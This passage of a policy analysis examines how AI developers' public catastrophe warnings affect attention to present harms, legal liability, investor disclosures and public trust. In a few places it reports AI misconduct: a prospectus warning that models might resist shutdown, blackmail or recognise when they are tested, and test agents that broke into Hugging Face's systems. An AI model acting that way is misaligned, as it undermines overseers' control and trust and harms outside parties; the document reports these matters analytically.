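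The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which missed the conventional threshold for significance by only a thousandth. A stronger reason to doubt it is that Study 3 did not replicate it. The p-value reported for Study 3 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, which makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely among its participants. But Study 3 wasn't an exact repeat. Half the participants in Study 2 were in Britain, and each participant rated one statement about immediate risks, whereas participants in Study 3 rated all of them. The fall may have been chance, or it may depend on the country or the statement.

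Participants were also more concerned about present harms to begin with. In every group in Study 3, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

The experiments have several limits. Participants saw a few headlines once, whereas anyone who followed the news in autumn 2026 heard warnings for weeks. All the data come from the first half of 2024. The headlines weren't designed to test whether a warning has a different effect when it comes from a company. A warning from Altman might persuade people more because he knows the technology, or less because he sells it. The test of distraction also measured ratings, not behaviour. Someone could still rate discrimination as a serious problem but write to Congress only about extinction.

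Critics' more basic reply is that their claim was always mainly about the officials who decide what goes into a bill and the experts who decide what to study, not about voters. A minister could devote a summit to extinction while the public kept worrying about jobs, and surveys of the public would not detect the shift in official attention. Evidence on institutions therefore matters more for this version of the hypothesis, but it includes no experiments.

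### What the news covers

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) covered what the paper classes as societal risks, mainly economic harm and deception. A third (32.9%) covered legal problems and rights, such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risk appeared in 7.2% and environmental harm in 1.9%. An article could count towards more than one category.

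The articles were sorted by GPT-4o, a language model. Allaham and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that it had put about 15% of the harms in a plainly wrong category. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but errors on that scale are unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference between societal and existential risk. A larger problem is that the study weights every article equally, so a front-page story about extinction counts as much as a short item about a data breach.

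*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that after ChatGPT's launch, the share of AI articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warning language became up to three times as common. Unexplained references to "AI risks" also became more frequent. This suggests a subtler kind of distraction, in which present harms get as many articles as before but readers find it harder to tell which danger an article means.

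News coverage emphasizes tangible social harms more than the research literature does, according to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). Misinformation, for instance, ranks seventh among the risks in a large collection of academic papers but is more prominent in the news. This difference gives the critics some support, since newspapers can cover present harms thoroughly while the specialists who advise governments concentrate on other risks.

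None of these studies covers 2026. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published that autumn, Ball complains that the AI industry itself has imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. Coverage may well have shifted after Coxon's resignation. Testing this would require a similar count of articles from before and after September 2026, with both the number and the share of articles on each present harm.

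### What legislatures take up

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed count of American government documents on AI. It covers 684 federal bills, laws, executive orders and other documents that were active between January 2020 and January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, classified each document by the risks it mentions and by whether it describes specific measures in detail.

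| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
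| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |

Privacy and fraud, which are present harms, appear in more documents than weapons and mass harm, which in turn appear in more than discrimination. AI pursuing its own goals, the fear behind most warnings about loss of control, appears about as rarely as inequality and worse jobs. If developers' warnings have come to dominate the federal agenda, they have done so mostly through weapons and hacking, and hacking is a present harm.

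The table combines six years, so it can't show whether the number of documents on discrimination fell after the extinction statement of May 2023, which would be evidence for the displacement hypothesis. It also combines enacted laws with bills that never became law. Hung and colleagues add that a low count doesn't prove neglect, since general laws against fraud or discrimination also apply to AI, and the collection they studied mostly leaves such laws out.

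State legislatures have passed far more AI laws than Congress, and most of these laws concern present harms. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) reports that states considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and that 38 states enacted roughly 100 laws. Most of this work dealt with concrete problems, such as protecting consumers and children. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted another 109 AI laws by 1 July, slightly behind the pace of the year before. The Trump administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI at all, so the slowdown isn't good evidence that talk of catastrophe distracted legislators.

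The number of AI laws depends on what counts as one. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* counts 276 enacted state bills, including budgets that pay for AI research. Looking at three particular harms is a better way to check whether talk of catastrophe displaces action on present harms.

Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker 2025 Enacted Legislation* lists two deepfake laws that Texas enacted in June 2025. One created a criminal offence covering obscene images that appear to show a child, and the other added penalties for using artificially generated media to exploit people financially. California passed its deepfake laws in 2024, during the fight over SB 1047.

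**Children.** California enacted SB 53, its law on catastrophic AI risk, on 29 September 2025, and a law on companion chatbots two weeks later. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), legislators in 34 states introduced close to 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and at least a dozen became law, more than in any other category of AI legislation. In Congress, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously passed a bill on 30 April to keep under-18s from using AI companions (Orrick, *AI Law Center*, 2026).

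The record on employment is much thinner. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) notes that some states were considering separate bills on AI at work. But Colorado weakened its law on AI discrimination, and only seven of the 684 federal documents contain detailed measures on inequality and worse jobs.

States passed laws on deepfakes and chatbots in the same years, and sometimes the same weeks, as they debated catastrophic risk, which counts against the claim that talk of catastrophe makes legislatures neglect present harms. Their record on employment fits the claim better, but there are other explanations. Hung and colleagues suggest that it is hard to agree on questions about who gains and who loses from AI. Hardly anyone lobbies for sexual images of children, whereas many employers want to use AI to screen applicants or replace staff.

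A defender of the hypothesis could answer that legislators who are short of time drop the most difficult subjects first, so warnings about extinction might displace a jobs bill but not a popular child safety bill. This is possible, but showing it would require evidence from a legislature, such as a committee that replaced hearings on employment with hearings on superintelligence.

Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 comes closer to showing displacement. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered harms to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers deliberately left most present harms to national governments and existing international processes, which they said could deal with them better. Swoboda and colleagues find the choice unsurprising, since climate summits also concentrate on global warming and leave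 air pollution to others. Still, ministers and experts spent most of the risk sessions on catastrophe, and whether present harms were neglected as a result depends on whether those governments and processes dealt with them.

### Where money and expertise go

Shortly after the extinction statement, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in the magazine Undark that extinction competes with present harms for finite money and attention. He thought most of the signatories he knew were genuinely worried, but said they had acknowledged this competition by asking people to make extinction a "priority". He also argued that companies might prefer to focus on extinction because reducing bias or job losses takes staff and money, which shareholders dislike. He expected action against extinction, by contrast, to consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic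 laboratories.

Calo's prediction looks too dismissive now that developers have paused training and Illinois requires outside audits. His comparison of costs is harder to reject, since OpenAI's safety framework still requires no work on discrimination or worse jobs. He also mentioned that investors had rewarded technology companies for laying off privacy, security and ethics staff. This shows that companies have a financial reason to neglect present harms, but not that warnings of extinction contributed to the neglect.

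Much of the evidence Swoboda and colleagues cite against displacement comes from an analysis done in late 2023, which covers only the first months after the extinction statement. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount nearly quadrupled. The foundation also renewed its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute with $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms.

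These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a slower change, because foundations take months to approve a grant and these donors had already chosen the subject. The hypothesis also predicts that talk of catastrophe will sway people who hadn't chosen yet, such as a new philanthropist or a graduate student deciding between research on discrimination and research on loss of control. That prediction is more interesting, but a few grants can't show how those people decided.

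For most topics, the same analysis found no clear relationship between Google searches about existential risk and searches about present harms or the people who work on them. When searches about existential risk were unusually high, searches about copyright tended to be lower and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League higher. The estimates assume that no other event affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely, so neither result deserves much weight. Campaigners on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the burst of publicity about extinction as before it.

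Expertise may be the scarcest resource. Suppose the agency that supervises Halden, the imaginary developer, has 20 testers, 10 of whom check models for discrimination. After Halden's warning, the agency moves four of those 10 to biological weapons. Its work on discrimination falls by 40%, even though no law has changed and public concern has not fallen. But if the warning persuades the legislature to fund 10 more testers, the agency can cover biological weapons without moving anyone. Staffing records from real agencies would show whether testers were moved or added. Counts of laws and articles don't show this, so the claim about expertise remains largely untested.

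### Whether displacement would be a mistake

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, disputes most critics' assumption that moving attention from present harms to catastrophe would be bad. The paper is a reply to the *Nature* editorial against talking about AI doomsday. Price argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He treats commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the whole species. By this standard, people who want to set the danger aside need to be extremely confident that they are right.

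One objection is that anyone could then demand unlimited attention by imagining a large enough disaster. Price accepts this as a general problem but says it doesn't apply here, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. However, those probabilities are opinions, and experts disagree about them enormously.

Price thinks regulation has to deal with both present harms and catastrophic risks, and that studying them together would waste less effort, partly because decisions about today's systems can limit later choices. Under his principle, the agency in the example should take biological weapons seriously. To decide how many of its 20 testers to move, it would also need to know how much harm each tester could prevent in either job.

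## What a public warning does to a company's legal responsibility

If people are injured, they may sue, and anything the developer said beforehand can become evidence. A warning may increase the company's responsibility by showing that it foresaw the harm. But people may blame the company less if it attributed the potential harm to the technology, its rivals or society at large.

Most of the relevant law is American state law, which varies by state. Judges developed it in cases about boats, cars and medicines and have had little chance to apply it to warnings of AI catastrophe.

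### Foreseeability and reasonable care

To win a negligence case, an injured person has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it didn't take reasonable care, and that this caused her injury. Reasonable care covers only foreseeable harm, which is the general kind that a sensible company in the same position would anticipate. A developer therefore gains little by keeping quiet about a danger that its competitors discuss openly. But a public warning makes the injured person's case easier to prove, because American rules of evidence generally let her quote a defendant's own statements against it.

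A specific warning is stronger evidence against a company than a general one. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that two of its models "showed elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in some settings, including small contributions to chemical weapons work, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). That report would help someone injured by such a weapon make a case against Anthropic. A prediction that AI might end the world would be much less useful to someone who followed a chatbot's bad medical advice, because it concerns a different kind of harm.

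A company can foresee a harm without being careless about it. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant who did not take a precaution was careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Courts rarely do the arithmetic, but in the formula's terms, a company's public warning may help establish the probability and size of the loss, though seldom the cost of preventing it.

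In many catastrophe scenarios a criminal misuses the model, and a stranger's deliberate crime can relieve a careless company of legal responsibility. Courts make an exception when the company's carelessness was its failure to guard against that kind of crime, as when a landlord ignores a broken lock in a building that burglars often target. A developer that has publicly described the crime will find it hard to argue that this exception does not apply.

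A developer might also argue that its rivals were taking the same risks. Hand rejected a similar argument in a 1932 case about the *T. J. Hooper*, a tug that lost its barge in a storm. The crew would have heard a warning on a working radio, but few tug owners supplied radios. Hand ruled against the owner because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A developer may therefore persuade a government by arguing that someone less careful would otherwise build the technology, but that argument is a poor defence against a charge of negligence.

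### The duty to warn

Manufacturers have a duty to warn of dangers that users wouldn't otherwise know about. Years of speeches about extinction risk probably don't fulfil that duty, because a warning has to reach the people at risk and describe the danger clearly enough for them to act on it. A parent who heard Altman tell senators about dangerous future models learned nothing about what ChatGPT might say to her son. Warning users also does little to protect bystanders, who may never have heard of the product. And under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a warning doesn't excuse a design that the manufacturer could reasonably have made safer.

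These rules apply to products, and courts have only begun to decide whether a chatbot is one. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies over the death of a 14-year-old boy, treating the company's chatbot app as a product for those claims. The parties later settled, so the case never reached a jury.

### Recklessness and punitive damages

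In many states, a court can award punitive damages against a company that was reckless, meaning that it knowingly ignored a serious risk. These damages punish the company and are added to the victim's compensation. The best-known example is the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness, and cheap changes would have reduced it. In 1978 a jury awarded one badly burned boy $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut this to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the reduced award.

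To show that a developer was reckless, a plaintiff has to prove that it knew about a risk and disregarded it. A public warning can prove that the developer knew, which helps the plaintiff if the developer did nothing else about the risk. If the developer also tested the model and delayed its release, the warning becomes part of the evidence that it took care.

Some scholars want to change these rules. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised the Illinois liability shield, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that ordinary damages can't deter the worst disasters, because a catastrophe might bankrupt the developer or leave nobody alive to sue. He proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, even if the company wasn't reckless. A court would then need an estimate of the larger risk,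 and the developer's own warnings would be an obvious source. He also proposed strict liability for some AI development, which would make developers pay for certain harms even if they had been careful. Warnings would matter less under that rule, because victims wouldn't have to prove what the developer foresaw.

### Florida quotes Altman

Florida has already used a developer's warnings in a lawsuit. On 1 June 2026 it sued OpenAI and Altman personally, alleging negligence, deceptive practices, fraud and other wrongs. The suit has ten counts and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

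The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) includes a section on what OpenAI and Altman knew. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, his later fears of an AI that could design pathogens or hack into computers, and a list of the guns, gold and gas masks he had ready in case AI attacked. The state argues that he prepared for his own safety while ignoring that of Floridians.

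The same complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to warn people about ChatGPT. The two accusations are compatible because they concern different dangers and different audiences. Altman's warnings were mostly about future systems. The state says OpenAI's advertisements showed people using ChatGPT to run a farm or look after their health and didn't mention that it makes mistakes.

The apocalyptic quotations are weak evidence that the injuries in the complaint, which include suicides, shootings and dependence on a chatbot, were foreseeable. A passage from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is more damaging. OpenAI wrote that the model, given unsafe input, might produce content such as "advice on committing crimes". Florida alleges that ChatGPT later gave practical advice to a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University, which is close to the harm OpenAI had described.

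These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes its responsibility. It replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved in two shootings to seek real-world support, according to a report carried by the radio station Country Classics 103.1. In an earlier case brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, OpenAI's defence cited the boy's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. A specific earlier warning helps plaintiffs most against that defence.

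### Warnings and consumer law

Under US consumer law, a company deceives people if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. A regulator usually doesn't have to prove intent to mislead. Courts often excuse vague boasts, so OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission" is harder to challenge than an assurance to parents that teenagers can use ChatGPT safely. If the company has warned elsewhere that the product is dangerous, a regulator can ask why it didn't tell the parents.

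Eight states made similar accusations against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI answered that it had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them. The states also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models share human values (Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, 2026). If a court agreed, it would use a consumer protection case to impose an obligation on catastrophic risk that Congress has never enacted.

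The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer law, is also investigating possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, an official confirmed on 30 September (The Pulse of NH, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). When the inquiry became public, the agency hadn't said whether it had found any violations (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials. It also plans to question their top executives, according to an unnamed source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

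Consumer law could also apply to an exaggerated warning. In 2024 the FTC acted against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. If critics are right that some warnings are unsupported claims about a product's power, a regulator could ask the company for evidence. The regulator would find this difficult with warnings about future models, because nobody can buy them yet.

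### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus describing the main risks. Investors can sue if it contains an important falsehood or omission, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. A warning in the prospectus protects the company from investors who might later claim they weren't told about a risk, so lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of.

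Anthropic published its prospectus in late October 2026. It devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX, which owns xAI, had used 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the finance professor Jay Ritter said that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's list included less common warnings that its models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail.

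| Subject | What Anthropic's people said in public | What Anthropic wrote for investors |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents could take over the internet (Amodei) | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
| Extinction | More than a 10% chance within a decade (Hubinger) | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
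| Safeguards | No plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Hubinger) | No guarantee that safeguards will be adequate |
| Speed | The industry should slow down (Amodei) | Models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could hurt the business |

Anthropic's prospectus is alarming for a prospectus but milder than the company's usual warnings. Mowshowitz, who writes online as thezvi, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and played down the danger "quite a lot". The difference is partly because a prospectus has to tell investors what could reduce the value of their shares, so Anthropic described even a disaster caused by another company as a threat to its own reputation.

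Listing extinction in Anthropic's filing is weak evidence that its directors believe the risk is real, because the law punishes a company much more for leaving out an important risk than for including a remote one. This weakens the argument The State of AI made before the filing, that talk of extinction had carried few consequences for Anthropic but would become more serious in a document signed by its directors.

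In a draft that Reuters reviewed in September, Anthropic wrote that models might recognise when someone was testing them, and that this created "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The draft gave no figure for safety spending, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic had separately said that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week.

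A company also has to say when a risk it describes has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors continue a suit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had described privacy failures as a possibility after discovering one. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool in 2025 to try to break into roughly 30 targets. The disclosure protects Anthropic from a similar claim by investors, but someone injured in a later attack could quote it to show that the company knew the danger was real.

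OpenAI has not published a prospectus. It filed a confidential draft in May 2026, and Altman said in September that the company would not list its shares that year, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a 'risk factor' in its business* reports that a document OpenAI gave to private investors in March listed its dependence on Microsoft, a possible chip shortage, and lawsuits, some over suicides. The article covers only some of the risks in that document, so it can't show how OpenAI would describe catastrophe in a prospectus.

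### "The model went rogue"

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Researchers later found that OpenAI had switched off the model's safeguards, set it impossible tasks and run it 1,200 times, according to 24sata's *Zašto nam tech divovi govore da će nas AI sve pobiti?*, an AI-assisted Croatian summary of a *Guardian* article. Press coverage had created the impression that the model had gone out of control.

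One could describe the incident as a model going rogue, or as OpenAI running many copies of a model without its usual safeguards and failing to contain them. Both descriptions can be accurate, but only the second describes conduct that a court could examine, because nobody can sue a model. A negligence case would be about who designed the test, who was watching it and what else they could have done.

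Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who used to lead Twitter's work on ethics in machine learning, coined the term "moral outsourcing" for talking about an AI system as if it had a mind and made choices, which transfers responsibility from the people who built it to the product. She has pointed out that people don't talk about ordinary appliances this way, for example by calling a toaster racist.

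Developers' documents contain many examples of language that attributes knowledge or harm to models. In the February report on chemical weapons, Anthropic described its models as "knowingly supporting" such work in small ways, although Anthropic's own knowledge is what matters legally. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) defined a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model". But Anthropic also promised in that policy to take its own precautions, so such language doesn't prove that a company is avoiding responsibility.

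The agents' independence matters in criminal law, where intent is important. If nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, OpenAI didn't intend the attack. Intent matters much less in negligence. A dog's owner, for example, may have to pay for a bite they didn't permit. Switching off safeguards isn't necessarily careless, since a company may need to do so to find out what a model is capable of, but it makes containment more important.

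Keith reported that Altman described the break-in as the most serious example of unexpected behaviour OpenAI had seen. But in 2023 Altman had named an AI that could hack into computers as a reason to be nervous. OpenAI may not have expected this particular attack, but a court would ask only whether OpenAI should have foreseen an attack of that general kind.

### Halden in court

Suppose Halden, the imaginary developer, publishes a report just before releasing a model, warning that the model sometimes helps people make chemical weapons. Halden puts the chance of a serious attack over the model's lifetime at 10%, and expects such an attack to injure 120 people and cost $2 million per person, or $240 million in total. A filter that would stop nine out of ten attacks would cost $15 million. Halden releases the model without it. A year later, someone uses the model in an attack that seriously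 injures 120 people.

Under ordinary negligence, the survivors start with Hand's formula. The filter would have reduced the chance of an attack by nine percentage points, a benefit of 0.09 × $240 million, or $21.6 million. The filter cost less than that, so Halden was careless by its own figures. If Halden had estimated the chance of an attack at 5%, the benefit would have been only $10.8 million, and skipping the filter might have been reasonable.

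Halden would have a harder time blaming the attacker because it predicted this crime in its own report. The survivors' hardest problem is proving causation. They have to show that the model made a real difference and that the filter would probably have stopped this attack. Halden will reply that the attacker could have used a competitor's model or a textbook, and the warning alone isn't enough to rebut that.

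If Halden installs the filter after the attack, the survivors generally can't use the installation to prove negligence. American courts exclude such evidence so that companies won't be afraid to make repairs. No equivalent general rule covers a frank warning published before the attack. Legislators could create one to encourage candour, but it would take away some of the survivors' best evidence.

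If the attack happens in a state with a liability shield like the one in Illinois's failed SB 3444, and Halden's published documents qualify it for protection, the survivors would have to prove recklessness or intent. Anat Lior, the Drexel law professor, told Munis that proving intent would be "very hard" where AI is involved. Recklessness may be easier to prove here, because Halden estimated the risk at one in ten and still decided not to spend the $15 million.

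| What Halden did | Ordinary negligence | Liability shield |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a vague warning, left out the filter | Survivors need experts to prove the risk was foreseeable | Survivors have little evidence of recklessness and probably get nothing |
| Gave the specific warning, left out the filter | Survivors have a strong case if they can prove causation | Survivors win only if the report persuades the court that Halden was reckless |
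| Gave the specific warning, added the filter, but the attacker got round it | Halden has good evidence of reasonable care | Halden is probably protected |

The report therefore helps Halden qualify for the shield, but it is also the survivors' best evidence for removing that protection. Because SB 3444 let developers decide how much detail to include, a cautious lawyer would have advised Halden to publish every required document and put as little as possible in each.

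## How the warnings affect public trust

People decide whether to believe a developer's warning and, separately, what to think of the company that gave it. They do so long before a court might rule on what the warning proves about the company's conduct.

A nurse might trust ChatGPT to draft her letters, distrust OpenAI, think AI could wipe out humanity, and believe that Altman is sincerely afraid of this. Any of these opinions could change without the others. Believing that Altman is afraid could lead her to trust OpenAI more for its honesty, or less for building the technology anyway. So it is hard to learn much about the effect of warnings from a poll on "trust in AI" unless it is clear whether the pollster asked about AI systems, the companies, the danger, or the sincerity of the people who warn of it.

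In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 American adults, 76% thought they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Many Americans still use AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 49% used chatbots, up from about a third in 2024. People can distrust AI for reasons unrelated to warnings of extinction, such as a chatbot inventing a train time, so the Quinnipiac figure is poor evidence of how those warnings affect trust.

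### How many people believe in the danger

Recent polls put the share of Americans who fear extinction from AI anywhere from 33% to 73%, mostly because pollsters worded the question differently. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes the earliest of the four polls cited here, a Yahoo News/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults. The other three came after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers a survey of 2,064 adults for Politico, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the university's own poll, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers one for ABC News and the Washington Post.

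| Poll | Date | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC/Washington Post | October 2026 | A high risk of human extinction | 33% |

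The three later polls conflict less than they seem to. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used Politico's total, which includes the 26% who chose "moderate". The other 37% thought the risk was significant or that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned, and in ABC's, 33% saw a high risk. About a third of American adults, or slightly more, therefore seem to hold the belief strongly, and another quarter to a third hold a milder version of it.

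Other dangers worry people more. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack into secure computers, and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. When Quinnipiac asked which was more concerning, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so by themselves.

### Trust in the companies

In Pew's February survey, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). In Quinnipiac's September survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. The 15-point difference can't be attributed to the September warnings, because trusting an executive is different from having confidence in a company's work.

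Distrust of AI developers isn't limited to the United States. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to get the public involved in reducing AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that 42% thought developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

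Quinnipiac's September poll covered both the danger and the companies. It found that 73% of American adults were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders. Because those figures add up to 147%, at least 47% must have held both opinions. These people share a fear that some AI leaders have expressed, but have little or no trust in the leaders themselves.

The warnings don't seem to make AI companies look responsible to the public, contrary to one version of the substitution argument. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% had followed the news that big AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Yet 73% worried that the companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But legislators might be easier to reassure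 than voters, and the public might have trusted the companies even less if they had kept quiet.

These polls also treat AI companies as a group, though some warn and others don't. In February, 44% of adults told Pew they used ChatGPT and only 6% said they used Claude, so many people who distrust "AI companies" may be thinking of OpenAI. To learn whether Anthropic gains or loses trust by warning, pollsters would have to ask about it by name and compare it with a company such as Nvidia.

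None of these answers shows whether people think the warnings are sincere. In the closest question, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 adults in May 2026 why AI companies encourage people to use AI, rather than why they warn about it. Big majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Smaller majorities also saw scientific progress and making tasks simpler as reasons. When YouGov had an AI system interview Americans about AI, 32% brought up corporate responsibility, a theme that included the companies' profit motives.

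Someone who thinks a company wants power could see its warnings as a trick or as an unusually honest admission. It would be better to ask whether developers warn mainly because they are worried, mainly because it benefits them, or for both reasons. The last option is essential because Serazio and other critics accept that a sincere warning can also sell AI.

### Who should set the rules

In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI. A majority (61%) chose some part of government, while 28% chose the technology industry, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The industry was the most popular single answer only because the question divided government into state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%).

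Other polls also show that most people don't want to leave the rules to the companies. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that in July 2023, two months after the extinction statement, 82% of 1,001 voters said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. The think tank that commissioned the poll favours a cautious approach to AI. In September 2026, 86% of adults in the Quinnipiac poll supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The wording may have raised support, because "independent" sounds appealing and the question didn't specify who would write the standards.

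In Pew's survey, 67% of Americans also had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026, and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But few thought either party was better at handling AI, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's performance on it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Voters who want a law but doubt that it will work may favour outside auditors partly for that reason.

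### The credibility problem

A company that believes its technology is dangerous can lose public trust whether or not it says so. If Halden, the imaginary developer, keeps quiet and its model later helps someone make a virus, people will think Halden was careless or hid what it knew. If Halden warns them and keeps building, they may conclude that it doesn't believe the warning and is manipulating them, or that it does believe it and is reckless. Axios observed in September that the obvious reply to a company that predicts vastly more powerful AI is to ask why it is racing to build it.

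Halden can answer that someone less careful would otherwise develop the technology first. But this defence persuades only people who already think Halden is more careful than its rivals, and most Americans have little trust in the people who run AI companies. People's own experience of AI makes the problem worse. Axios describes a typical manager who uses AI as a search engine and to improve emails, and who doesn't understand the fuss. A warning about the end of the world doesn't match anything such a user has seen the product do.

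In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two doubts that listeners may have about any speaker. They may think that his background has distorted what he knows, or that he isn't willing to say what he really thinks. An AI developer's chief executive is unusually well informed because he has seen models that nobody outside the company has, but people doubt that he is being frank because he has billions of dollars at stake. An academic scientist has less to gain but no access to unreleased models. An official may be able to get that access, but listeners may judge him by his party, particularly since Trump has called the warnings a hoax.

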